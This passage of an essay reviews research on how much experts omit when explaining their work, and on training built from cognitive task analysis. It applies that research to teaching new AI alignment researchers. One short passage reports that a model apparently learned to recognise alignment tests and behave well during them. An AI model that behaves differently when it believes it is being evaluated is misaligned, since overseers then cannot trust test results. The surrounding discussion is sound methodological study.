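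A bigger limitation is that the set contains only causes somebody has thought of. The people who copied a laser lead without knowing that its length mattered could not have planted that problem for anyone else. Old mysteries that a team eventually solved would make good additions, as long as the participants don't remember them. One candidate is the probable bug someone spotted in the training code from Nanda's video.

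## Measuring how much was recovered

The usual measure of how much an expert leaves out is the omission rate, the share of known steps or decision points missing from the expert's account. Most such measurements can't count steps that no expert has mentioned, because analysts score each expert against a list of things that experts have stated. A set of planted cases has a similar weakness, since it can include only causes that somebody has thought of.

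### Surgeons who left out half the steps

In the best-described study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The trainees were beginners who only watched, and the researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory and answered an analyst's prepared questions. The analyst used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and the decision points, then checked the teaching recordings against both lists.

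| Share mentioned while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps: how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decision points | 43% | 25% | 38% |

A surgeon who told the trainee to get past a bend in the colon got credit for "what" but not for "how". One of the decision points was how hard to push without causing harm, a threshold of the kind novices in any field need. The paper gives the number of decision points as both 14 and 16. The appendix lists 16, and 25 percent of 14 isn't a whole number, so 16 is probably right.

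The surgeons may have left some things out on purpose, to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan and colleagues asked for the second description partly for this reason, but the percentages come from the teaching recordings. They also used only one analyst, so nobody knows whether another would have produced the same list.

A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), looked at teaching and interviews separately. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and then interviewed them. They also recruited three more surgeons for the analysis that produced the "gold standard" list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out 51 percent of the list's 27 actions, 71 percent of its 14 items of clinical knowledge and 73 percent of its 5 decisions.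 They explained how to perform only 13 percent of the actions.

Together, these figures mean the experts mentioned about 40 percent of the list while teaching. They mentioned 44 percent in the interview before the analyst asked any specific questions, so concern for a beginner seems to explain little of what they had left out. Specific questions raised the average to 66 percent, or 31 of the 46 items.

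Swaby and colleagues repeat the often-quoted warning that experts omit up to 70 percent. That figure is about right for the decisions and clinical knowledge in the second study, but too high for naming the actions, about half of which the experts mentioned. The 73 percent is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from three people and five decisions. Applying 70 percent to alignment researchers means extrapolating from a few surgeons performing standard procedures.

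The experts left out 26 items when they spoke freely but supplied 11 of them when questioned, so they could put at least those 11 into words. The other 15 may have been automated, or the experts may do the procedure differently. But other surgeons had stated those items, or they wouldn't have been on the list, so the omissions don't show that the knowledge was impossible to put into words. Some omissions may also be tactful because, as Hoffman points out, many of practitioners' useful strategies depart from what they are officially supposed to do.

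### Researchers describing their own experiments

In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (2010), David Feldon studied people whose work is much closer to alignment research. He examined how researchers with different amounts of expertise explained their problem-solving while they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. The study was microgenetic, meaning that it followed the process closely as it unfolded. The researchers' explanations were "largely inaccurate", and inaccurate statements were more common where abstract processes such as mental modelling (imagining how something works) and assessing the situation were more frequent.

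This is discouraging, because an alignment researcher who asks what a model might be doing is using a mental model. But the association doesn't prove that the statements about mental models were the inaccurate ones. Someone who spends longer on a problem may do more abstract thinking and make more statements of every kind, including wrong ones.

An earlier conference paper puts a number on what researchers leave out. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, identified three strategies, each of which people used at various levels of expertise:

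- start with a strong prediction from a theory and interpret the results in relation to it;
- start with a very complex exploratory design, to make it likelier that a suggestive pattern will appear;
- use the simplest possible designs and add up the results one at a time.

People described these strategies clearly but omitted at least 48 percent of the steps they had taken, so a clear summary is poor evidence that an account is complete. For example, a researcher might truthfully say "I always start with the easiest check" but leave out that they reread the scoring rule and decided that it needed checking.

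Feldon compared people's accounts with the steps they had taken. This is much better than comparing the accounts with what other experts say, because a step that nobody mentions can still count as an omission if it leaves a trace. But a list of steps may give opening a file as much weight as abandoning a hypothesis, so an analyst should report omissions at decision points separately.

### Right predictions with wrong explanations

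People can also make a good judgment and explain it badly. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, asked 60 people, mostly students, to predict the paths of moving objects and explain each prediction in writing. The problems included a ball rolling off a cliff and a rocket that drifts sideways through space, then fires its engine for two seconds. The study counted half of the participants as experienced because they had taken at least one college physics course with laboratory work, but they were hardly experts.

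On average, the experienced people gave incorrect explanations for 50 percent of their correct predictions, compared with 68 percent for the others. In a second experiment, Cooke and Breedin asked 148 people to write their explanations as if for someone who knew nothing about the problem, and used a stricter standard for who counted as experienced. This time the experienced people predicted 95 percent of the paths correctly, but still explained a third of these incorrectly.

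Most of the incorrect explanations were incomplete rather than false. Of the 514 in the first experiment, 348 left out a necessary factor, such as the ball's sideways speed, or were vague or just restated the problem. Another 83 relied on something like impetus, an internal force that supposedly keeps an object moving until it runs out. No such force exists, yet about half of these explanations accompanied a correct path. An analyst who knew that someone believed in impetus would still have had trouble predicting their answers.

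People also applied their knowledge unevenly. The cliff and rocket problems depend on the same principle, since each combines steady motion in one direction with acceleration at right angles to it. Participants in the first experiment answered 72 percent of the cliff problems correctly but only 31 percent of the rocket problems. An analyst who records a researcher's rule should therefore also record cases where the researcher used it and cases where they didn't.

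Cooke and Breedin concluded that predicting and explaining are separate tasks. Someone may predict a path from the diagram, then build an explanation from the problem's wording. If they are right, an interviewer's wording could supply part of an expert's reasoning.

In *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics*, Ranney (1994) objected that short written answers can't reveal what people know, because nobody can ask the writer what they meant. Ranney also thought the study grouped several different ideas under "impetus", and noted that people who gave impetus explanations were about twice as likely to be wrong as those who didn't. Cooke and Breedin replied that Ranney was mistaken to think written reports inferior to structured interviews.

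Ranney's objection is strong where an explanation was merely vague, since a follow-up question might have filled the gap. So the study is better evidence that unaided explanations are incomplete than that people misunderstand their own thinking. Cooke and Breedin also didn't test whether someone else could work out the same paths from the explanations, which an alignment team would most want to know.

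### What another expert adds

If one expert leaves out most of a task, the obvious remedy is to ask more experts. Chao and Salvendy (1994) measured how much procedural knowledge they could acquire from different numbers of experts, for tasks that included debugging. Feldon (2007), in *Implications of research on expertise*, cites their study as evidence that experts' self-reports are often incomplete or inaccurate. For colonoscopy, Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because studies in other fields had suggested that two to five experts were enough. Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, in *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, recorded 20 experts for the same procedure.

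Suppose each expert states a share p of the steps, and the steps that one expert omits have nothing to do with the steps that another omits. Then n experts together should state this share:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each expert independently has a 30 percent chance of stating any given step, three experts together cover an average of 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, of the steps, and six cover 88 percent. But experts in the same field often learned from the same people and have stopped noticing the same things. Suppose instead that, of 100 steps, every expert has a 75 percent chance of stating each of the same 40, and nobody can state the other 60. Each expert still states 30 steps on average, but further interviews add much less.

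| Experts interviewed | Steps covered if omissions are independent | Added by the last expert | Steps covered if nobody can state 60 of them | Added by the last expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 21 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 66 | 15 | 39 | 2 |
| 6 | 88 | 5 | 40 | Almost none |

In the second situation, an analyst would greatly overestimate how much of the task each expert stated. After three interviews, hardly anything new is coming up, which is the usual signal to stop. The combined list has about 40 steps, so the analyst would calculate that each expert stated 75 percent of the task. The true figure is 30 percent, because the list leaves out the 60 steps that nobody stated.

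The overlap between two experts' lists gives another estimate. Suppose one researcher lists 18 decision points and another lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The first researcher's list contains two-thirds of the second's. If it also contains two-thirds of all the decision points there are, the total is 18 ÷ ⅔:

18 × 15 / 10 = 27

The joint list has 18 + 15 − 10 = 23 decision points, or 85 percent of the estimated total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

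This estimate fails when the two lists aren't independent. If the researchers had shared an office for years and had 14 decision points in common, the estimated total would be 19, and their joint list of 19 would look nearly complete. Nine more decision points that neither could state would leave the estimate unchanged, whether they shared 14 points or 10. With 10 shared points, the true total might then be 36, and the joint list would cover 64 percent of it. The estimate can also be too high, because an interpretability researcher and someone who designs evaluations may have few decision points in common if they do different jobs.

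The analyst also has to decide which entries match. One researcher may say "check the scorer" and the other "see whether vague answers lose marks". If the analyst accepts 8 matches instead of 10, the estimate rises from 27 to 34. Someone else should match the lists separately, and the analyst should report a range of estimates.

The analyst needs a source other than the experts' accounts to find what no expert mentions. Screen recordings and agent logs show some of the steps that people took without mentioning them. In planted cases, the designer knows at least one set of steps that leads to the cause. Hoffman also suggests leaving some official procedures unread at first so that the analyst can later use them to check the analysis. An alignment team could similarly set aside a few old project records until it has written up its interviews.

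### Coder agreement and false reasons

An omission rate also depends on how generously a coder gives credit. Surgeon C got credit for half the steps when saying what to do was enough, but for only about a quarter when the surgeon had to say how. For research judgment, a coder might give one mark for "check whether the scorer is wrong" and another for naming what to compare.

Practice can improve agreement between coders. In Cooke and Breedin's first experiment, two judges agreed on 88 percent of explanations. In the second, the judges first trained on 15 people's answers, then agreed on 97 percent of the rest. If each judge marked explanations incorrect at about the rate in the final tally, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.71 and 0.93. The tasks differed slightly, so training may not fully explain the improvement. High agreement shows only that two people sorted the same words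 in the same way, not that an explanation is true.

An expert's account can have a low omission rate and still contain many false reasons, because the omission rate measures only what the expert left out. The analyst should report accuracy as well as coverage. Suppose recordings and tests establish 20 cues that a researcher uses. If the researcher names 12 cues and 9 of them are among the 20, the account covers 45 percent of the cues and is 75 percent accurate. After further questions, the researcher might name 20 cues, of which 12 are right. Coverage would rise to 60 percent, but accuracy would fall to 60 percent.

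False reasons are hard to spot because, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, people tend to give plausible ones. The most direct check, also suggested for agent logs, is to compare judgments of two versions of a report that differ only in the supposed cue. Where possible, different researchers should see each version, because someone who sees both will guess the purpose.

Analysts can also usefully ask a colleague who didn't make the decision why someone might have made it. If the colleague guesses the same reasons the expert gave, the expert may have been guessing too. The reasons could still be true, since good reasons are often obvious, but the analyst has learned little from the interview that a colleague couldn't have provided.

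### Predicting the expert's next choice

Counting steps measures judgment only indirectly. A better test is whether someone who reads the material can predict what the expert will do next, similar to the test for rules drawn from the first half of a notebook. The decision points should come from projects that weren't used in the interviews.

One group of readers would get the material from the interviews. Another would get general research advice of about the same length, because any sensible advice may improve predictions a little. Researchers don't always make the same choice twice, so the analyst should give the expert some of the same decisions months later, with the details disguised. The expert's agreement with their own earlier choices sets a realistic upper limit on the readers' accuracy.

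Suppose readers with general advice predict 45 percent of the choices, readers with the interview material predict 60 percent, and the expert repeats 80 percent. The share of the expert's predictable judgment that the material added is:

(60 − 45) / (80 − 45) = 43%

This figure is much closer to what "how much was recovered" should mean than the share of steps listed. It excludes whatever the general advice already supplied, and a long list that nobody can use doesn't raise it. But it applies only to the kinds of decision tested, and a small test would make it very imprecise. A good chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 60 percent would require about 170 predictions from each group, or more if the same few readers make them all.

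An analyst could use an AI model to make thousands of predictions with little effort. To find out which parts of the material are informative, the analyst could remove one cue at a time and see which removals make the predictions worse. The expert's published work may be in the model's training data, though, so unpublished decisions would give a fairer test. Human readers would still have to take part, because material that helps a model may not help a junior researcher.

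Accurate predictions of an expert's choices show only that the material describes the expert. Knowing that Wen and colleagues' experts often favoured the more mathematical idea would help readers predict those experts' choices, but not pick better ideas themselves. So a team also needs to test whether the material helps readers do better on new problems with known answers.

For this the analyst could use planted cases like those in the shutdown and deception examples, with causes the experts hadn't discussed. Readers given the interview material and readers given general advice would diagnose the same cases under the same time limit. The experts should attempt the cases too, since there is little point in passing on their method for problems they can't solve. If readers of the interview material can predict an expert's choices but don't solve more cases than the other group, the interviews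 may have recorded the expert's habits accurately but nothing that helps. If they solve more cases but can't predict the expert's choices, they may have learned a sound method that the expert doesn't use. A full training trial would also measure whether any benefit lasts.

### The cost of each useful cue

Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their analysis took about 30 hours, in line with an earlier estimate of 30 to 35 hours of effort for each hour of focused expertise. It produced 26 steps and 16 decision points, or one for about every 43 minutes of analysis. But the surgeons had already explained some of these while teaching. The lists added 13 explanations of how to do a step and 9 decision points to what Surgeon A had said, or one addition for about every 80 minutes of analysis.

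Much of that time went to tasks such as transcription, which software has since made faster. Expert time is harder to save, and in alignment research it is probably the scarcer resource. The comparison below uses invented figures for an interview and a review of agent logs. The interview's 60 analyst hours follow the older estimate.

| | Two-hour interview | Log review with a 20-minute follow-up |
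|---|---|---|
| Cues found | 12 | 5 |
| Not already written down | 8 | 4 |
| Of those, confirmed by a test | 6 | 2 |
| Analyst hours | 60 | 25 |
| Confirmed new cues per expert hour | 3 | 6 |
| Confirmed new cues per analyst hour | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The log review finds twice as many cues per hour of expert time, but the interview finds slightly more per hour of analyst time and more in total. The better choice depends on whether expert or analyst time is scarcer. The rates will fall as the work goes on, as they did with the sixth expert in the earlier calculation.

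Cues also differ in value, but this table counts one that saves ten minutes of debugging the same as one that stops a team from spending four months on a scoring error. The analyst could ask colleagues to estimate how often each cue would come up and how serious it would be to miss it, then compare those estimates with past incidents. By that measure, a sixth interview that produced only one new cue might be the most worthwhile, though nobody could know that before conducting it.

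## Building training from the results and testing it

A decision table records what an expert noticed, chose and rejected, but a newcomer can read one and still make the usual mistake. Someone who knows that the researcher fixed the scoring rule before fine-tuning more copies may still fine-tune first when a similar problem turns up in a different evaluation. Teachers therefore need to turn the table into cases where the learner has to make the decision.

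### From a decision table to a lesson

Each column of the table has a use in a lesson. The examples here continue the invented case of the 19 deceptive answers.

| Column of the table | Use in a lesson | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Put them in the case material without pointing them out | Forty transcripts in which the scorer flags some vague answers and passes others with much the same wording |
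| Decision | Stop the case and ask what to do next | The researcher has a free afternoon and one processor |
| Alternatives | Offer them as options to rank | Fine-tune five more copies; ask two colleagues to rescore the answers |
| Likely novice error | Add it as a tempting option | Adjust the test prompt until the rise goes away |
| What would have changed the choice | Write a second version in which a different option is best | Two colleagues have already rescored the answers and agree with the scorer |

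The second version of the case is easy to leave out, but it may matter most, because having both versions makes the learner look at the evidence. A learner who sees only the first could conclude that the scorer is always to blame.

A sensible course would start with a fully worked case, including what the expert expected before each test. The next case could leave the last decision to the learner, and later cases could leave every decision to them. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* warns that teachers who work from a list of learning outcomes may train each skill separately and neglect the whole task. For example, drilling learners in spotting cut-off answers is useful, but they also have to practise deciding when to look for them.

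### Comparing answers with a panel of experts

ShadowBox is a training method in which learners compare their decisions with those of experts who have worked through the same case. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it to prepare officers for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe the procedure:

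1. A panel of experts works through a written case. At each decision point they rank several options and give their reasons.
2. The course designer combines their answers, keeping a minority view where they disagree.
3. The trainee works through the same case, ranks the same options and writes down reasons.
4. The trainee reads the experts' rankings and reasons, then notes what the experts noticed that the trainee had missed.

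The options can be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for. The experts don't have to attend, which would suit alignment teams whose experts have little time.

In the invented case, suppose two of three experts rank rescoring first because a faulty scorer would give wrong scores to five more copies too. The third agrees about the scorer but would still start the fine-tuning that evening, since it runs unattended. A learner who chose rescoring only because it was quick would have picked the panel's top choice but could still learn from the experts' reasons.

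Klein and Borders trace the last step partly to a 1950 study by Bloom and Broder, who gave the think-aloud records of students who did well on multiple-choice tests to students who did badly. The weaker students worked out the differences for themselves, and their scores rose. A team that already has think-aloud records could try this with very little editing.

Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who each worked through four cases in a day. On the last case, the 14 who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who hadn't. He didn't adjust for how well the officers did at the start, and he led the discussions himself, so some of the benefit may have come from him.

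Klein and Borders removed the discussion leader and used cases about military encounters with civilians. Twenty-nine Marines who saw the experts' answers agreed with the panel's first choice on 46 percent of decisions in their first case and 59 percent in their fourth. Another 31 Marines, who ranked the options and wrote reasons but got no feedback, agreed on 44 percent in their fourth case. The final gap between the groups was 0.63 standard deviations, or about half a decision per case, since each case had only three or four decisions. All the Marines who got feedback came from one base and about half of the others came from another, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. In a second evaluation, 30 new Army officers did the cases on tablets in an average of 47 minutes and improved from 48 to 58 percent, but there was no comparison group.

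These results show that people can learn to answer more like an expert panel in one to three hours, but not that the panel was right. Klein and Borders dropped five of their eight experts because their answers didn't fit the trust-building approach the training was meant to teach. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an alignment team that dropped five of eight researchers for the same reason would be deciding the answers in advance. Klein and Borders also acknowledge that they don't know whether agreement with experts improves work on the job. Both had ties to the company that sells the training.

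An alignment team could choose its panel by performance on planted cases. Colleagues' ratings would be a poor basis because the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed so little about proposals. Learners should see the experts' reasons before the true cause, to limit hindsight bias. It would also help to ask learners both what they would do and what they think the panel would do, as the Marine study did. A learner who can predict the panel's choice but chooses differently has understood the experts and disagrees with them, and will sometimes be right to disagree.

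Klein and Borders believe, without data, that small-group exercises led by a skilled instructor teach better than ShadowBox. A new researcher with a good mentor may therefore gain little from ShadowBox.

### What the average of 0.87 covers

Other trials have measured the effect of CTA-based training on knowledge or skill. In 2013 Tofel-Grehl and Feldon combined 56 comparisons from 20 studies and found a mean Hedges's g of 0.871. Hedges's g is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.87 means the average person trained with CTA material scored higher than 81 percent of the control group.

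The control groups generally had teaching too, but it was based on other sources, such as a professor's own lectures or a traditional surgical curriculum. The average therefore estimates what CTA adds to ordinary instruction, which is the right comparison for a team that already trains its newcomers.

The average effect is less certain than 56 comparisons would suggest. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon counted comparisons from the same study separately, so a study with four outcomes had four times the influence of a study with one, however many people took part. Weighting the studies by their numbers of participants lowers the average from about 0.87 to about 0.69. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.846. If all 56 were independent, the 95 percent interval for the mean would run from about 0.64 to 1.10. If they contain only as much information as 20 independent results with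 the same spread, it would run from about 0.48 to 1.27.

Tofel-Grehl and Feldon also give averages by method, with a g of 0.329 for the critical decision method and 1.598 for PARI, the Air Force's staged interview about faults. The figure for the critical decision method matches the average of four comparisons from a single surgical study, and the PARI figure matches three military studies. The difference could come from the trainees, the tasks or the tests rather than the method, so it gives an alignment team no reason to prefer PARI.

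Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021) found even larger effects in a later review, *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*. The benefit was 1.36 standard deviations for knowledge of a procedure and 2.06 for technical performance, each based on four randomised trials. An effect of 2.06 would put the average trainee above 98 percent of the control group.

Published results from small trials tend to overstate effects. The 12 studies in the review had 27 participants on average. In a trial of that size, split evenly, a difference has to reach about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If researchers or journals are less likely to publish trials that fall short, the average of the published ones will be too high. In one trial, the CTA group used an interactive website while the control group used a printed manual, so the website itself may have helped.

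Knowledge and skill didn't always improve together. In one trial of an emergency airway operation, trainees taught with a CTA-based curriculum knew no more about the procedure than those taught with a traditional one, but they performed it better. Only one study, which taught trainees to place a tube in a large vein, measured results on real patients. The CTA group had no complications and the other group had two, which is too few to show much.

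Two trials compared the technique of medical students and found no clear benefit from the training. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some experience of surgery before they can use an expert's finer points. That may be so, but the expert content may also have been poor, and neither trial documented how it was obtained. An alignment team could reasonably wait to teach expert cues until newcomers have run a few experiments, so that a cue such as "the answers stop mid-sentence" reminds them of something they have seen.

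### Teaching biology students to interpret results

Surgeons learn procedures whose steps experts mostly agree on. The trial closest to research judgment is *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction* (Feldon, Timmer and colleagues, 2010), which tested the effects of CTA on laboratory reports and student retention in an introductory biology course. Its effects among 298 students were about 0.23 to 0.31, roughly a third of the average across all the studies. With that many students, an effect of 0.27 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.04 to 0.50, or wider if students in the same class tended to do similarly well.

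*Self-Efficacy Change Associated with a Cognitive Load-Based Intervention* (Feldon, Franco and colleagues, 2018) later analysed five terms of such a course. The 2,078 students were mostly in their first year and may include those in the earlier trial. Besides lectures and laboratory work, they watched short weekly videos about how to do biological research, from spotting a pattern in data to drawing a conclusion that the data justify.

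Eight of these videos had two versions. For one, an experienced biology professor with several teaching awards gave his own short lectures. For the other, Feldon interviewed three experts in biological research, and the professor read a script based on the interviews. The professor recorded his own lectures first, so that the scripts couldn't influence them. In both versions he wore the same clothes, sat in the same room and covered the same topics. His own lectures tended to explain abstract principles and illustrate them with examples, whereas the scripts set out a series of actions and decisions.

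The researchers randomly assigned whole laboratory classes to one version or the other. Each teaching assistant taught only one version, and neither the assistants nor the students knew a study was under way. Students got a little course credit for watching each video at home, then watched it again in class and discussed it briefly. Slightly fewer students watched at home in the CTA group (82 percent, against 87 percent), so extra viewing can't explain that group's results.

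The course ended with an investigation of fruit-fly genetics that lasted several weeks. The students had to work out the genes of the parent flies and whether certain traits followed the standard pattern of inheritance. The course supplied the question, the hypothesis and the method, and each class pooled its observations. Each student then wrote a report alone and decided how to analyse and interpret the data. Markers scored four aspects of the reports:

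| Part of the report | What the markers looked for | Clear benefit from the CTA videos? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Why the question matters; accurate use of earlier work | No |
| Hypotheses | Whether they are testable and scientifically worthwhile | No |
| Results | Choice, presentation and analysis of data | No |
| Discussion | Conclusions that follow from the data, other explanations, limitations, significance | Yes, 0.36 standard deviations |

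Feldon and colleagues had a good reason to put most weight on the discussion, although one benefit out of four would normally suggest luck. Everyone had the same hypothesis and method, so there was less room for differences elsewhere. The discussion is also the part most like the decisions an alignment researcher faces after an odd result, since the writer has to consider other explanations and how much the evidence supports.

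An effect of 0.36 puts the average student in the CTA group above 64 percent of the comparison group. The effect is modest, but the eight videos lasted only 5 to 10 minutes each, and the comparison was with an award-winning teacher. Forty-two students from outside the course rated the two versions as taking about the same mental effort, so the extra detail apparently didn't make the lessons harder to follow.

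Scores on an initial test of scientific reasoning explained much less of the variation in the CTA group's reports than in the control group's. Feldon and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings that specific, step-by-step teaching weakens the link between aptitude and achievement. Detailed instruction may most help people who wouldn't work out the missing steps on their own. If so, it should help less in an alignment programme that admits only very strong reasoners.

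The researchers suspected that students leave biology partly because their teachers skip steps without realising it, so the project looked at retention. Retention also affects how to interpret the report scores. In the larger analysis, each measure was missing for at most about a third of students, including some who had dropped the course or never handed in a report. If the CTA videos kept some struggling students in the course, those students' reports would have lowered the CTA group's average and hidden part of the benefit. The scores would instead have overstated the benefit if struggling students were more likely to leave the CTA group than the other group. A trial should therefore report who left each group as well as how the rest performed.

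Students in the CTA group also became more confident that they could do well in the laboratory course, by 0.61 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for the quality of their reports. But report quality accounted for only 0.1 percent of the variation in their final confidence, compared with 2.4 percent in the control group. Confidence may keep a student in biology, but it can both help and harm someone who has to decide whether a model is deceptive. A course for alignment researchers should check whether people become more accurate as well as more confident.

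### Expert knowledge or fuller teaching

The biology students who saw the CTA videos may have benefited from the three experts' knowledge, from the detailed, orderly script, or from both. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe raise this problem about earlier trials in general, in which CTA supplied the content and instructional designers decided how to present it.

Feldon and Stowe analysed the lessons from both groups in an experiment that was still running, apparently the biology course. They compared the effect of more specific content with that of presenting it as a procedure or as a set of concepts, and found that specificity explained significantly more than the format did. This makes it less likely that the step-by-step format alone accounts for the effect. But each student saw one complete set of videos, so an analysis of the scripts can't show how much of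 the learning was due to the content and how much to its arrangement. Specific content also doesn't have to come from experts, since a competent postgraduate with a textbook and a few weeks might have written an equally detailed script.

A trial with four courses could separate the two explanations:

| | Taught as written advice | Taught through cases with decisions and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Content from published advice and competent non-experts | What many newcomers get now | Good teaching without expert interviews |
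| Content from interviews with experts | Expert knowledge in a plain form | The full CTA-based course |

The designers should write all four courses to the same length and level of detail. If the two courses with cases work equally well and beat the two without, a team should spend its money on writing cases rather than on interviewing experts. If the courses based on interviews do better in both formats, the experts' knowledge is helping. Interview material might instead help only people who practise with it, which a trial with two groups would miss.

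The typical CTA trial compares the bottom-right cell of this table with something close to the top-left cell. The result helps a team decide whether to adopt the whole package, but it is little help in judging whether the interviews were worth an expert's time.

### A trial for new alignment researchers

Few alignment teams could find enough participants for four groups, so their most informative trial would compare the two courses that use cases. Both groups would get good teaching, and only the source of the content would differ.

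1. Recruit people who have run a few experiments. Give each of them four planted cases as a pre-test, then assign individuals to the courses at random.
2. Teach both groups for six hours over two weeks, with the same designer, the same number of cases and the same kind of feedback.
3. A week later, and again after three months, give everyone new cases to diagnose. The causes should be ones that neither course covered, and in some cases nothing should be wrong.
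4. Ask each person to name the cause, state how sure they are, and predict what would happen to the result if someone removed it.
5. Have two people mark the answers without knowing who took which course. Someone else should first remove any phrases that one of the courses taught, because these would give the writer away.
6. Publish the scoring rules and the main comparison before the trial starts.

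Marking a learner's answer against a planted cause takes much less judgment than marking an essay. It also avoids ShadowBox's weakness, because a learner can score higher than the experts.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the expected effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations, with the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, each group needs about:

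n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Expected effect | Basis | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Average of the 56 comparisons | 21 |
| 0.69 | The same studies weighted by participants | 33 |
| 0.36 | Discussion sections in the larger biology analysis | 122 |
| 0.27 | Middle of the range in the 298-student trial | 216 |

The biology figures are the better guide because those students were learning to interpret evidence. If newcomers' scores on ten cases have a standard deviation of two cases, an effect of 0.27 would raise the average score by about half a case, which would be worth six hours' work. But a team that planned for an effect of 0.87 and recruited 21 people per group would have only about a 14 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.27. To be significant, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.6, more than twice the true one.

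Even 216 people per group may be too few for this comparison. The biology control group had ordinary lectures, whereas the control group here would get a well-designed course. If half of an effect of 0.27 came from better teaching, detecting the other half would take about 860 people per group.

Adjusting for a pre-test whose scores correlate at 0.6 with the final scores cuts the required sample from 216 per group to 138. Several training programmes could also run the same trial and pool their results. A team that can recruit only 40 people could still run the trial, as long as it reports the range of effects that fit the data and doesn't treat a non-significant result as proof that the interviews were useless. Assigning whole teams to a course would stop colleagues from swapping notes but need more people, because members of a team tend to resemble each other.

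Both groups should have the same AI tools, and these should be the ones participants would use at work. The team should also give the cases to an AI model alone, with and without each course's written material. In TasteVal, the best model outdid the experts. If a model similarly diagnoses the cases better than the trained newcomers, the material may be more useful in the model's instructions than in a course, and the newcomers may need practice in checking the model's diagnosis.

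### How soon the lessons go out of date

Cues from alignment research can stop working as models change, whereas surgeons can expect next year's patients to have much the same anatomy. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens, but a few examples suggest that some cues last a year or two at most. Detailed advice on judging sparse autoencoders, collected from Nanda's team in early 2024, would have been much less useful to that team by the end of 2025. Cues for stopping a training run early matter less to a researcher whose agents now watch the runs.

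A cue can also reverse its meaning. Good behaviour in an alignment test used to be mildly reassuring, but once Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned to recognise such tests, perfect behaviour became a reason to ask whether the model knew it was being tested. A newcomer who had memorised the old cue would be worse off than one who had never heard of it, because they would still take the good behaviour as reassurance.

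General habits, such as measuring how much a score varies between identical runs, should last much longer than specialised cues. But Schunn and Anderson's results suggest that newcomers trained in experimental science probably have these habits already. The cues they lack are the most likely to go out of date, so a team can't avoid outdated training by teaching only general habits.

The team can at least find out which cues no longer work. The course should list each cue with a date, the models and tools on which the expert saw it, and the reason it works, if known. When the team starts using a new model, it can rebuild the planted cases on that model and check whether each cue still points to the right cause. An agent could probably do much of the rebuilding, so the expert could concentrate on the cues that failed and on mistakes that nobody had seen before.

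If a fifth of the remaining cues stopped working every six months, only 41 percent would still be good after two years. A trial that took two years to recruit 432 people would spend its second half teaching material that was badly out of date, and its result would apply to a course no longer worth using. Updating both courses every few months during the trial, on a schedule fixed in advance, would make more sense. The trial would then test a team's routine for interviewing experts and refreshing its lessons, which the team could keep using after the individual cues stopped working.
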